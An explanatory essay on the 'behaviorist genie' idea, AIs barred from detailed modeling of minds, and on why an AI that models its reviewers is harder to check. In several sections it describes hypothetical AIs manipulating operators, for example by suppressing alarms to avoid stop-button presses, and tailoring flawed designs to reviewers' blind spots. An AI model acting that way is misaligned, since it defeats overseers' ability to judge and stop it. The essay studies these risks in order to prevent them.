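# Behaviorist genies: task AIs that carry out instructions without modeling human minds

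## What a behaviorist genie is

A behaviorist genie is a proposed type of AI that carries out tasks for people and understands the physical world in depth. Its designers prevent it from modeling minds except in a few simple, approved ways. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), described the idea in about 2015. He suspected that several dangers of advanced AI depend on the AI having a detailed understanding of minds, and that an AI without it could still do very valuable work.

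Suppose an engineer asks an AI to design an alloy that keeps its strength at 1,100 °C and that an ordinary foundry can cast. Suppose also that the AI models its operator, the person who gives it instructions and judges the result. Besides working out the metallurgy, it predicts what the engineer probably means by "ordinary foundry", which trade-offs she would accept, and what kind of report she tends to approve. Most of this is helpful. But the AI may also predict that she won't read the fatigue data. If it chooses designs by how likely she is to approve them, an alloy that looks excellent but cracks in its second year may score as well as a good one.

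A second AI, which is roughly a behaviorist genie, knows just as much metallurgy but almost nothing about the engineer. It receives the temperature, strength and casting limits as numbers, searches for compositions that meet them, and reports what it found. If she forgot to rule out a toxic metal, it can't guess that she would object, because it has no model of her. It may well give her a bad design, but it doesn't know her blind spots, so it can't tailor the design to them.

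### The definition and the name

"Genie" comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification of advanced AIs. A genie, or task-directed AGI (artificial general intelligence), carries out a series of orders from people, each of limited scope. *Task-directed AGI*, a page on Arbital, a website of articles about mathematics and AI safety, specifies that a bounded amount of effort and resources must be enough to complete each order, as with designing an alloy. A "Sovereign", by contrast, acts on its own in pursuit of long-term goals, such as making the world better, which has no end point. A genie might be easier to make safe because it can ask its user questions during a task, because it needs only as much power as the task requires, and because describing how to do one task safely may be simpler than describing everything people value. The page describes this gain as only a step from "impossibly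 difficult" to "insanely difficult". A disadvantage, according to the page, is that users are tempted to misuse a genie for as long as they have it, whereas the temptation with a Sovereign falls mainly in the development phase.

On Arbital, Yudkowsky defines a behaviorist genie as an AI "averted from modeling minds in more detail than some whitelisted class of models". "Minds" here includes other AIs as well as people, and possibly the AI's own mind. The limit is on detail, so the genie may still model people as long as its models belong to the approved class. The alloy designer could know that people are burned at temperatures that don't affect steel, that a foundry crew works in shifts, and that customers buy less of a metal when its price rises. Yudkowsky also allowed that the genie might have a richer model of some of its programmers' intentions, though not one detailed enough to manipulate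 them with.

LessWrong, a forum for discussion of rationality and AI, preserves the drafts of the page. He first called the idea a "Butlerian genie" or "AI Butler", after a commandment in Frank Herbert's novel *Dune*: "Thou shalt not make a machine in the likeness of a human mind." He then changed the name to "mindblind genie", and later to the present one. The definition changed too. In the early drafts the AI must not model minds "overly well" or "beyond some point"; later there is an "allowed cap", and finally a class of permitted models. The last version is better because it gives engineers a list of models they can inspect one at a time, which "overly well" does not.

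The name refers to behaviorism, the school of psychology that B. F. Skinner led in the middle of the twentieth century. Behaviorists explained what an animal or a person does by its surroundings and its history of reward and punishment, and avoided talk of inner mental states. Skinner objected that such talk directs attention to "fictional causal variables", as a blog essay from ABA International, an association of behavior analysts, puts it. A behaviorist genie would also avoid inner mental states, but for a different reason. Skinner thought they made for bad explanations, while Yudkowsky wants to withhold them from an AI because a very capable one might use them to explain behavior far too well.

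### Four hazards, five goals

The restriction is a response to four hazards, all of which seemed to Yudkowsky to involve an advanced model of human or AI minds.

One risk of modeling human minds is mindcrime, Bostrom's term for moral harm done inside an AI's computations. An AI that tries to predict a person as accurately as it can might end up running a simulation so detailed that it is itself a moral patient, a being whose welfare matters for its own sake. The AI might delete the simulation once it has its answer.

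Another is the deception or manipulation of programmers. An AI that can predict how its programmers will react to what it shows them can choose what to show them so that they miss its faults.

Recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and the improved version then makes further improvements, is on the list because an AI with a good theory of how minds work could use it to design better ones. An AI that understood little about cognition, including its own, would find it harder to begin this process.

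The last and oddest hazard is modeling distant hostile superintelligences, very powerful minds elsewhere in the universe that the AI has never observed. According to the one-line description in Arbital's *By Editor* index, such minds may be able to "hack" a local AI if its preferences depend on the environment it thinks it is most likely in. The distant mind doesn't need to send a signal, because the harm comes from the local AI working out what that mind would do and reacting to it.

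These hazards call for different limits. A table of how one programmer responded to each of a thousand past reports is surely not a person, so it raises no worry about mindcrime, but it could be very useful for manipulating that programmer. A detailed simulation of a stranger who died long ago might raise that worry, but would be of little use for manipulation. This is presumably why Yudkowsky, when he turned to design, split the aim into five overlapping but distinct goals. He gave a separate list of what a design might need, and the two lists pair up roughly as follows.

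| Goal | What a design might need |
|---|---|
| (a) No mindcrime when modeling humans | A class of human models that clearly are not sentient, and a reliable way to tell whenever the AI tries to model a human |
| (b) No models of distant superintelligences or alien civilizations | A way to notice such an attempt, then stop it or remove the incentive for it |
| (c) No manipulation of programmers | Approved models too weak to manipulate with, even if the programmers get a special, richer one |
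| (d) No mindcrime in the AI's own internal processes | A screen for every subprogram and every change the AI makes to itself |
| (e) Self-improvement somewhat less accessible | Nothing separate: the screen in (d) and limits on self-modeling would have to do the work |

For (a) and (d), Yudkowsky also wanted a nonperson predicate, a test that returns either "definitely not a person" or "don't know" for a program, and never returns "definitely not a person" for a person. All of these limits are epistemic exclusions, which keep an AI from modeling some part of reality or allow it only crude models of that part. They have to survive any changes the AI makes to itself.

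Goal (b) looks easier than (a) in one respect. We see no aliens, so an AI that never thinks about them should understand everything else just as well. But people affect nearly everything an AI on Earth could study. Yudkowsky's requirement for (a) therefore also covers cases where the AI models something that humans only partly affect, such as the price of nickel for the alloy designer.

### Two ways to build one

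Yudkowsky saw two broad families of design. In one, the AI has a clean design, may be able to modify itself, and monitors its own thinking. It detects when a modeling problem is about to become a problem about minds and sends it to an approved model. Suppose the AI is planning how to cast the new alloy and has to know how quickly the crew will pour it. The best available answer would come from modeling how tired the crew are, whether they trust the new procedure, and how they behave with a supervisor watching. The AI detects that this would mean modeling minds and uses an approved model instead, such as a table of average pouring times, so its plan is a little worse than it could have been.

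Detection is harder than routing. Nothing in a record of metal prices shows that traders' hopes and fears produced it, yet an AI trying to improve its forecast has good reason to model them. If the detector misses such cases, the AI will have a human model outside the approved class without anyone knowing.

The other family avoids the detector by starting with little ability to model people. These are AIs with known algorithms that do not improve themselves, which Arbital abbreviates to KANSI. Their builders choose and limit every capability. The alloy designer would have modules for crystal structure, heat flow and cost, each with a known method and a known range of models it can form. The builders must still prevent spillover, the growth of new human models elsewhere in the system. That task fits naturally with a general ban on self-modification and on building further agents.

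Human monitors could also approve each new subject before the AI may study it. Never approving "distant superintelligences" or "ways to manipulate programmers" might then provide most of the needed protection, provided that nothing bypasses the list, even by accident. Yudkowsky recognized that this would require a great deal of sustained vigilance. In his example of a bad case, the AI asks to open a new human-modeling domain every second and a person checks each one by hand, which comes to 86,400 checks a day.

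### Reservations and early objections

Yudkowsky called the behaviorist genie one of "fairly few open candidates" for a restriction that makes an AI safer without making it useless. He thought an AI with great command of material things could still achieve something decisive, with inventing and deploying nanotechnology as the stock example. In a draft sentence that he later cut, he described behaviorist genies as a tentative idea, not a settled research path.

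Yudkowsky also thought that most of the other safety problems would remain. Building a behaviorist genie would still require most of the theory of safe genies, and the genie would need to be corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown from the people in charge. In the alloy example, an AI that pursued its order too hard could strip a region of its nickel or poison a river with waste from its trials, even with no insight into anyone's mind. He hoped the restriction would make the remaining problems significantly easier.

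He thought this approach had serious drawbacks. Keeping an AI ignorant of cognitive science, its programmers and itself rules out several obvious routes to progress, including ways for it to learn what people value, and affects even how it interprets single commands. He allowed that other genies may be easier to build, and that it may be very hard to find a class of models that is useful without being dangerous.

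Paul Christiano, a researcher working on rival approaches to AI safety, doubted that the idea deserved attention until more urgent work was done. In a comment on Arbital's *Behaviorist genie* page, he wrote that it would be shocking if people accepted such a massive loss of effectiveness for safety. He also found it hard to imagine an AI that its makers could more or less control only until it started thinking about people. He argued that such a system has something deeply wrong with it that will probably cause harm in some other way. I think this second point is the stronger objection to any hope that the restriction could rescue an otherwise unsafe design. It is a weaker objection to Yudkowsky's actual position, which already calls for solving most of the other problems.

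Christiano and Yudkowsky also disagreed, under Arbital's page on task-directed AGI, about whether an AI can follow orders well without predicting the person who gives them. Christiano did not think it could, because an instruction such as "do no harm" seemed to him to require predicting what the user would call harm. Yudkowsky replied that a cautious genie asked for a burrito could make one, keep side effects small and report any large effects it expected, so that a person could check them. It could do this without being able to predict what people would think about the long-term effects of AI burrito-making on society. He thought such a genie was plausibly much easier to build than an AI with a full and correct model of human judgment.

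Christiano then proposed a test case in which a genie that works safely with human involvement has most of its consultations replaced by predictions of the human's answers. He argued that the altered genie should fail catastrophically only if a prediction is wrong or the original would have failed too. Yudkowsky (2015) accepted this with caveats, but expected the predictions to fail at the most critical moments in most genies worth building. He imagined ten barrels that a human can look into and an AI cannot. Nine hold red balls, and the human calls each of them red. The AI then predicts "red" for the tenth, which holds white balls. The guess is reasonable given the AI's data, but the human would immediately see that it is wrong. The example supports keeping a person involved, but it does not settle how much the AI must know about that person to understand an order in the first place.

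### From 2008 to 2019

The worry about mindcrime predates the idea of a behaviorist genie. In his 2008 essay *Nonperson Predicates*, Yudkowsky pointed out that an AI told to model the world may form models of people that are people themselves. It might try out millions of such models as hypotheses and discard each one that failed. At the time, he proposed excluding those models from the hypotheses the AI may consider. His concern was for the simulated people, not the safety of the AI's operators.

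The Arbital pages added the operators. Yudkowsky's comment on the burrito dispute is dated 31 December 2015, so the page on task-directed AGI existed by then, and the page on behaviorist genies probably comes from about the same time. *Eliezer’s Lost Alignment Articles / The Arbital Sequence* dates the site's alignment writing to about 2015 to 2017. Arbital closed in 2017, and the LessWrong team later moved its public pages to their own site with MIRI's help, as *Arbital has been imported to LessWrong* explains.

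In 2019 the safety researchers Ramana Kumar of DeepMind and Scott Garrabrant made a wider case for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models*. Their main concern was that an AI's work is harder to check when the AI models the people judging it. They observed that the leading practical proposals for safe AI all had human modeling built into their basic setup, and they asked for more engineering work on approaches without it. Unlike Yudkowsky, they thought that, to the extent that modeling humans is a bad idea, it is best not to do it at all, and they wanted designers to make that choice early. By that standard, a behaviorist genie is a compromise because it still uses an approved class of crude models.

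Kumar and Garrabrant used "human models" for models of human preferences that an AI learns from what people say, do or approve of, and for models or imitations of other parts of human thought and behavior. In this broad sense, a human model is any part of an AI that carries information about how people think, choose or judge, whether designed or learned. The table of pouring times is a human model if the crew's choices affect the times, and so is anything a system trained on human writing has learned about the writers. A behaviorist genie may contain the table, but whether it may contain anything like what that system learned depends on how much detail the approved class allows.

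## When predicting people counts as modeling their minds

Yudkowsky's definition of a behaviorist genie doesn't specify where modeling a mind begins. An AI that counts how often its operator halts a test has information about her, but hardly anyone would call that count a model of her mind. An AI that simulated her brain cell by cell would have such a model by any definition. Many prediction methods lie between these two, and the hazards that worried Yudkowsky begin at different points among them.

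### Five ways to predict a stop button

Suppose the alloy-designing AI now runs a test furnace while the operator watches a console with a stop button. She has pressed the button in 12 of 200 runs. The crudest way for the AI to predict her behavior is to use this base rate, which gives a 6% chance that she will press the button in the next run, regardless of what happens during it.

A table of stimulus and response gives better predictions. The console showed a red alarm in 20 of the runs, and she pressed the button in 10 of those. She pressed it in only 2 of the other 180. The AI therefore predicts a 50% chance that she will press the button after a red alarm and about a 1% chance otherwise. Skinner would probably have accepted this table as behaviorist, since it links what she sees to what she does and leaves out everything in between.

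If the engineers add an orange warning, the table has no entry for it. The AI could still predict the operator's reaction by inferring a hidden trait. For example, it might infer from her record and those of other operators that she is more cautious than most, and so expect her to react strongly to the orange warning too. Trait-ToM, a neural network described in *Learning Theory of Mind via Dynamic Traits Attribution* (2022), predicts behavior from an inferred trait in this way.

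A model of the operator's beliefs and wants goes further than the table. Suppose a colleague tells her that the red alarm is faulty. An AI that knows she wants to save the crucible and now believes the alarm means nothing predicts that she will ignore it, while the table still gives 50%. The most detailed method is a simulation that reproduces how she reads the console, hesitates and decides.

| What the AI uses | What it can predict | Hazards that could begin here |
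|---|---|---|
| Base rate | How often she presses on average | None of the four |
| Table of stimulus and response | Her reaction to displays she has seen before | Manipulation, if the AI chooses the displays |
| Hidden trait | Her reaction to similar new displays | Manipulation of people the AI has little data on |
| Beliefs and wants | Her reaction to situations nobody has met | Planned deception, reasoning about distant minds, perhaps some help with self-improvement |
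| Detailed simulation | Almost anything she might do | Mindcrime |

Even a simple predictor can enable manipulation if its predictions vary with something the AI controls. The table meets this condition if the AI decides when to show the red alarm, but the base rate does not. If the alarm itself prompts her to interrupt, the AI can cut the chance of an interruption from 50% to 1% by leaving the alarm off, without knowing why this works.

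Nobody has a record of how distant superintelligences behave, so an AI can't build a base rate or a table for them. It would have to reason from what such a mind might want and believe. Mindcrime becomes a serious worry only with a detailed simulation, or with a model of beliefs and wants so rich that it amounts to one. Whether such a simulation would be a person is a hard question. An approved class that stopped just short of modeling beliefs and wants would therefore address the risk from distant superintelligences and most of the risk of mindcrime, but would leave a good deal of room for manipulation.

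### How to tell which method an AI uses

Engineers might not know which of these methods an AI has learned, so one way to decide whether it models minds is by its behavior alone. The philosopher Daniel Dennett observed that we often predict what things will do by assuming they have certain beliefs and desires and act sensibly on them. He called this the intentional stance, and held that anything it predicts reliably and in detail really has beliefs. By extension, the AI models the operator's mind if the best way to predict the AI is to assume it has beliefs about her beliefs. For example, if it stops using the red alarm and phones her instead once she has heard that the alarm is faulty, the natural description is that it thinks she won't believe the alarm.

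In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued that behavior can't settle questions of this kind, though his subject was intelligence. The number of conversations that two people could type in an hour is vast but finite, so a large team of programmers could in principle list every one in which one party's replies are all sensible. To make the replies convincing, they might write what somebody's aunt would say. Each time a judge types a remark, a machine finds the listed conversations that begin with the whole exchange so far, picks one at random and prints its next line. The machine would talk as sensibly as the aunt, but Block said it had "the intelligence of a toaster" because the programmers had done all the thinking beforehand.

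*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, accepts that his machine lacks intelligence but holds that its linguistic behavior, rather than its inner processes, shows this. Even if that is right, the machine is a useful example here. Suppose a genie had a similar table for its operator. If the console can show 10 displays and changes once a minute, an hour allows 10⁶⁰ sequences, and the table lists her response to each. Like the smaller table of a programmer's past responses, this table isn't a person but could be used for manipulation. It would be as useful for that as a perfect theory of her mind. But whoever compiled it may have had to simulate her. A designer therefore has to look at what the AI can predict to judge the risk of manipulation, and at how it gets the predictions to judge the risk of mindcrime.

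No real AI could store such a table, which would have more entries than the Earth has atoms. An AI that predicted her well across all those sequences would have to use patterns in her behavior, and her beliefs and wants are an obvious candidate.

Engineers with access to an AI's internal activity can look for these directly by training a probe, a small program that learns to read a particular fact off that activity. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes a 2024 experiment of this kind with Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, two small language models (systems that learn to predict text). The experimenters gave the models false-belief stories, in which a character misses an event that the reader knows about. In the classic version, Maxi puts chocolate in a blue cupboard and goes out, his mother moves it to a green one, and the reader has to say where Maxi will look for it. Probes could read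 the character's belief and the true state of affairs separately. When the experimenters pushed the models' activity in the directions the probes had found, the models' answers changed, even on tasks other than the one used to train the probe.

That last step matters because a probe alone can mislead. The probe may compute part of the belief itself instead of reading all of it from the AI. It may also detect information that the AI never uses. And if a probe finds nothing, the AI may still encode the belief in a form that the probe can't read.

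Mutual information is a measure that doesn't depend on how the AI encodes anything. In the furnace example, the uncertainty about the button is 0.33 bits per run, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. Knowing whether the alarm is on reduces the uncertainty about the button to 0.18 bits on average. The mutual information between alarm and button is the difference, about 0.15 bits.

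As a criterion for modeling minds, this figure is too broad. The operator tends to press the button when the furnace is hot, so even a thermometer shares information with her decisions. A designer could correct for this by running many copies of the AI, each with a different operator, and asking how much a copy's internal state *A* adds to the physical facts *W* in predicting its operator's button *B*:

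I(A; B | W) = H(B | W) − H(B | W, A)

Here H is the remaining uncertainty. A thermometer scores zero, and a copy that has learned its own operator's habits scores higher. But general psychology that every copy shares also scores zero, because it doesn't vary from one copy to the next. The measure therefore detects an AI's knowledge of a particular person but can miss its knowledge of people in general. It also gives a lookup table the same score as a model of beliefs and desires if both make the same predictions.

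### Whether good control requires a model

All this assumes that an AI can be competent without modeling the people around it. But according to a well-known slogan from cybernetics, every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system. An AI that keeps a foundry running well would then have to be a model of the operator too, if she is part of the foundry.

The slogan comes from the title of Conant and Ashby's 1970 paper, *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model*. Their theorem concerns a regulator whose responses R combine with the system's states S to produce outcomes Z. Regulation succeeds when the outcomes are as predictable as possible, meaning their entropy H(Z) is minimal. Conant and Ashby proved that the simplest regulator that achieves this gives one fixed response to each state, so R = h(S) for some function h.

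The proof is by contradiction. Suppose an optimal regulator sometimes responds to the same state in two ways that lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability toward the more common outcome would make the outcomes more predictable, so the regulator was not optimal. All its responses to a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome, and it can drop all but one of them without making the outcomes less predictable.

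The "model" is only the function h, which can be trivial. If a cooling pump at full power always holds the furnace at the same temperature, then a controller that always runs the pump at full power is a good regulator. Its h assigns the same response to every state, so it contains no information about the furnace. The theorem's standard of success is also strange. A furnace that melts down in every run would meet it, since its outcomes are perfectly predictable. Conant and Ashby noted that regulators that aren't models can be just as successful, though they are needlessly complex.

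Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, proved something much closer to the slogan. They consider an agent in an environment with finitely many states, all reachable from one another, whose rules don't change over time. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions to choose from, and picks its actions deterministically. Its goals are sequences of up to *n* sub-goals, or a choice between several such sequences. For each goal, its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times that of the best possible agent. Then anyone who can set it goals and watch its choices can work out the probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state, with an error of at most

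√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The method offers the agent a bet. Suppose the state includes whether the operator presses the button. The agent must either take action *a*, then show her the red alarm 20 times and get at most *k* presses, or take action *b*, then show it 20 times and get more than *k*. A competent agent chooses the more likely branch, so its first action shows which one that is. If she presses half the time, the agent will switch branches when *k* is near 10, and dividing *k* at the switch by 20 gives an estimate of the probability. For an agent with δ = 0.1 and goals of 201 sub-goals, the formula limits the error for a 50% event to about 5 percentage points. For a 1% event, the possible error is about 1 point, as large as the probability itself, so the agent may know almost nothing about rare reactions.

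Richens and colleagues also tested the method on agents that violated its assumptions. In a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions, every agent they trained failed completely at some goals. The method still recovered the environment's rules with a low average error, which shrank as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

Richens and colleagues proved the opposite for agents that aim only at the very next state. Even if such an agent is optimal, its choices put no useful limits on the probabilities, because its preference for one action over another doesn't reveal how likely either is to work. A short horizon therefore removes the proof that the AI contains a model of the operator's reactions, but the AI can still exploit them. To always show the display least likely to make her press the button, it needs only a ranking of displays.

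The theorem may not rule out a behaviorist genie, because the recovered model need not contain any beliefs or wants. It is a table of stimulus and response that gives the probability of each next state after each action. The theorem also establishes only that the agent's choices encode this table, not that the agent consults it when planning. The term "world model" is loose enough to cover this implicit encoding. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that even a policy for choosing actions can count as implicitly containing a world model.

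The assumption that the agent sees everything matters more, because the operator's beliefs are hidden. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extended the result to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state, but the goals in that extension still refer to the true hidden states. Cifuentes points out that if the goals refer only to what the agent can observe, an agent can be optimal without knowing the hidden states. The theorem may therefore not apply to the operator's mind when a genie's goals mention the button but never her opinions. Cifuentes leaves open exactly what one could recover from such an agent.

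The proof also recovers each probability from goals that depend on that event. An AI could be very good with metals and very bad at goals that depend on the operator's reactions, and the theorem would then guarantee only that it knows about metals. But if the operator can stop any run in the foundry, completing a long series of castings also depends on her reactions. Competence at such plans pushes the AI toward learning at least a table of what makes her stop it.

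### What language models have learned

Nobody has built a behaviorist genie, but language models show which methods of prediction emerge when an AI learns from human writing. In *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) tested 17 open-weight models on 192 variants of the false-belief test. In half the variants, the character doesn't see the object being moved. In the other half she does, so her belief is true. Some versions of the question state what she "thinks", and others say only that she "goes to get" the object.

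The word "thinks" mattered a great deal. The table shows the share of correct answers from two sizes of OLMo 2, an open model. The researchers could search its training data to confirm that the stories weren't in it.

| Story and wording | OLMo 2, 13 billion parameters | OLMo 2, 32 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| False belief, "thinks" | 94% | 98% |
| False belief, "goes to get" | 54% | 83% |
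| True belief, "thinks" | 19% | 35% |
| True belief, "goes to get" | 90% | 75% |

People answered 83% of the false-belief questions correctly in an earlier study, so a test with only the first row would have made both models look better than people. The true-belief rows suggest that the models use a cruder method. Writers often use "thinks" for someone who is mistaken, and the models seem to have learned to expect a mistake wherever the word appears, even when the character watched the object move.

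Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested whether this association drives the answers. In a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2, they computed the difference in internal activity between the two wordings and added it while the model processed stories without "thinks". The model got better at false beliefs and worse at true ones. On the stop-button scale, this counts as an entry in a table, but they caution that the pattern doesn't rule out some genuine reasoning about beliefs as well.

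Other work on open models supports the same conclusion. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026) reports that only 14 of 41 open models were sensitive to what a character knew, and that the best reached 74.5% accuracy, roughly the level of the much older GPT-3. *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models* (2026) includes a test about a character who can't be mistaken about where an object is, because she moved it. The 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 still favored the old location when asked where she thinks the object is.

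*GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) tested whether GPT-4o could predict which of two containers a character would open, a box beside him or a basket 50 steps away, given what he believed was inside each and which fruit he liked. Across all 243 combinations, the model's answers matched a formula with beliefs, desires and effort better than they matched simpler formulas. The researchers then translated every problem into a choice between a film starting in 5 minutes and one starting in 90. The logic was identical, so an AI with a general model of how beliefs and wants cause actions should have given matching answers, but the correlation between GPT-4o's two sets of answers was only 0.48.

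The match was also uneven when GPT-4o had to infer the causes of an action. Its inferences about beliefs correlated at 0.78 between the two settings, and those about desires at 0.18. Even within one setting, when the researchers fed the inferred beliefs and desires back in, the model often failed to predict the action they were supposed to explain. Muchovej and colleagues concluded that the model's social skill doesn't come from a single coherent model of minds. That seems right for the version they tested, from May 2024. They also expected other language models to perform similarly, but that claim has less support, and there is evidence that newer models do better.

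In *Assessing mentalization in humans and large language models* (2026), agents based on GPT-5 formed accurate beliefs about their opponents in a strategic game at every level of nested reasoning ("what she thinks I think"). Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues tested something closer to the genie's hazards in *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026). They told six models to give characters particular beliefs without talking to them, by sending people in and out of rooms and moving objects. To make someone falsely believe that the coffee machine is in the kitchen, a model might let her see it there, send her out, and then move it.

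GPT-5 succeeded in about 80% of 600 tasks and was the only model to beat the human participants, though its results varied more with the story's setting. All the models found it easier to create true beliefs than false ones. Claude Sonnet 4.5's odds of success were about a sixth as high when the belief was false. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and stronger models have followed, so these results are best read as a lower bound on what current models can do.

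Newer models are still better at inferring mental states than at using those inferences. In *DialToM* (2026), models were good at inferring what speakers in a dialogue believed and wanted, but most failed to pick the continuation that fitted those states, and several scored near or below chance. An AI may therefore have only part of a theory of mind, and a single overall score may not show which part.

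### Predicting people without explaining them

A system can also predict people very well without a theory of mind that anyone can identify. In *Centaur* (2024; published in *Nature* in 2025), Binz, Akata and colleagues trained the language model Llama 3.1 70B further on Psych-101, a dataset of over 10 million choices that more than 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. The resulting model, also called Centaur, predicted the choices of people outside its training data better than existing cognitive models did. The further training also made its internal activity more like human brain activity. Binz and colleagues took this as a sign that the model captures something about how people think.

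*Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) questions the inference that a model shares people's cognitive mechanisms because it matches their behavior. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur leads away from a unified theory of cognition and toward a model of behavior without cognition.

This is a serious complaint for cognitive science, since a good forecast may explain nothing. If the critics are right, Centaur contains no model of minds in their sense, so a rule against modeling minds might still allow a behaviorist genie to use it. Yet an AI that could use Centaur to predict an operator's response to each display before showing it would be well equipped to steer that operator. The name "behaviorist genie" is slightly unfortunate, because a purely behaviorist model of people may be as useful for manipulating them as any other.

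### What a designer could measure

A designer who worries about manipulation can measure the AI's influence directly, without first deciding what counts as a model. In some furnace runs the AI chooses the displays, and in others a fixed rule chooses them. If the furnace runs equally hot in both but the operator presses the button in 2% of the AI's runs and 6% of the others, the AI's choices are making her less likely to press it. Because presses are rare, the designer would need about 370 runs of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

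Measuring how much information the AI holds about her is harder. The designer could train a small predictor on the temperature, the alarm and other physical facts, then train it again with the AI's internal activity added. If the second version predicts her presses better, the AI holds information about her, or about people in general, that goes beyond the physical facts. The improvement gives only a lower limit on that information, because a better predictor might extract more. Certifying that an AI holds little of it would require an upper limit, which neither probes nor predictors provide.

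To test whether the AI tracks her beliefs in particular, the designer can change only what she knows. The designer adds a note to the AI's records that a colleague has told her the alarm is faulty, and keeps the furnace, the alarm and the task the same. If the AI's plan changes, something in the AI responds to her beliefs. The situation must be new to the AI, because otherwise a table entry could produce the same change. Repeating the test in a different setting with the same logic, as Muchovej and colleagues did with fruit and films, would help to separate a general model of minds from a collection of narrow habits. A genie's designer would hope for a low correlation between the settings, which they counted as a failure.

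These tests are for models that the AI has learned. Engineers can inspect the approved models directly, and for those the stop-button example suggests a rule of leaving out any input that the AI can control. Under this rule, a model could predict the operator's presses from the hour of the day, as long as the AI doesn't choose the hours, but not from the type of display, which the AI controls.

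## Why an AI that models its judges is harder to check

Every test of a genie ends with a person reading the results and deciding whether to trust the AI. If the AI has a model of that person, its work may look good to her because it is good or because it suits her way of judging. Kumar and Garrabrant give this as their main reason for caution in *Thoughts on Human Models*, and the problem applies even to an AI with no hostile aims.

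### A transit system for a new city

In their example, developers want an AI to design the mass transit system of a new city. They are fairly confident that the AI is safe, but not certain. They first test it in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what it can affect, using data about an invented city. Then they try stranger cities to see how it handles unfamiliar cases. Each time, the AI returns a reasonable-looking network with supporting arguments and metrics. The developers must now decide whether to run it on the real city and build what it proposes.

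Kumar and Garrabrant would trust the design more readily if the AI did not model people. They argue that what people approve with limited time and information differs from what they want on reflection. A reviewer wants a transit network that still works in ten years, but she can only judge the documents in front of her. They also assume that some bad designs would win her approval, and that these may be easier to produce than good ones. An AI that models her judgment will then fit its designs partly to that judgment, and her review will miss the resulting flaws because it relies on the same judgment. An AI that knows only about transit also makes mistakes, but it can't tailor them to what she would overlook.

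Kumar and Garrabrant compare an AI that models its judges to a student who studies past tests instead of the material. The higher the student's score, the weaker it is as evidence of what the student knows. By their definition, an audit must be independent of whatever the AI learned from.

The weakest premise is that an AI with a model of the reviewer will fit its designs to what she would approve. Knowing this doesn't by itself make an AI seek her approval. An AI that minimizes average travel time could know a great deal about reviewers and have no reason to please them. The premise is much more plausible when an AI's training rewards approval, as it commonly does for chat assistants.

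### What tailoring does to a review

Suppose that 10% of an AI's transit designs are good, and that reviewers pass 90% of the good designs and 10% of the bad ones. Now suppose that a second AI produces just as many good designs but can tailor its bad ones to the reviewers, so that 90% of those pass too. Out of 1,000 designs from each:

| | No tailoring | Tailoring |
|---|---|---|
| Good designs that pass | 90 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
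| Bad designs that pass | 90 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Chance that a passing design is good | 50% | 10% |

With tailoring, the review is worthless, because a design that passes has a 10% chance of being good, the same as before the review. The reviewers may not notice, since the pass rate has risen from 18% to 90%, which is also what it would be if the AI produced only good designs.

An AI's designs become harder to check when their flaws match the reviewer's blind spots. Kumar and Garrabrant express the problem as higher mutual information between the AI's outputs and human judgment. Taken literally, this is too broad, because it also covers the excellent audit a perfect reviewer would give, with verdicts that depend on the designs as closely as possible. In the example, tailoring reduces the information the verdict gives about whether a design is good from 0.21 bits to zero.

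A human model may also improve the designs, since people will ride the trains. But with these numbers, the tailoring AI would have to get more than half of its designs right to make up for a useless review, compared with 10% for the AI without a human model. This depends on having competent reviewers. If they pass half of all bad designs anyway, a passing design from the AI without a human model is good only 17% of the time, so tailoring designs to the reviewers does much less damage to the review.

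Replacing the reviewers helps only if the AI has learned the habits of particular people, because a good general model of human judgment would also cover the replacements. A better remedy is to measure something that doesn't depend on anyone's approval, such as by building one line and timing the passengers, though someone still has to choose what to measure.

### Search by the AI and selection by developers

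Some pressure toward designs that fool reviewers remains even when the AI has no human models. Developers who notice a flawed design will reject it, debug the AI and try again. Over many rounds, this favors versions whose flaws they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant call this outer-loop optimization and consider it weaker than in-loop optimization, in which the AI itself uses its model of the reviewers to search for outputs it expects them to rate highly.

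The difference comes largely from the number of candidates examined. If one candidate design in a thousand is a decoy, meaning a bad design that looks better than any good one, developers who examine ten candidates have about a 1% chance of meeting a decoy. An AI that scores 10,000 candidates against an accurate model of the reviewers will almost certainly find a decoy and choose it, because decoys score highest.

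Current training methods fall somewhere between these cases. In reinforcement learning, an automatic procedure repeatedly adjusts a model toward whatever earns reward. If the reward is human approval, this can select for manipulation even in a system with no explicit model of people. Developers also select against misbehavior themselves. *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (OpenAI, 2026) observed that developers turn misbehavior they catch in use into new tests, then improve their models on those tests. Misbehavior that occurs only when nobody is watching could survive this process because developers don't catch it.

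### When a bug flips the sign

Kumar and Garrabrant's argument from bugs is that programmers may implement even a correct theory of safe AI wrongly, so designs that differ slightly from the intended one should be safe too. In their toy example, an AI meant for a limited task ends up pursuing some objective without limit and with the wrong sign. A puzzle-solving AI would then work to leave puzzles unsolved, but an AI built to satisfy human preferences would seek out what people least want, and could find it because it has a model of their preferences.

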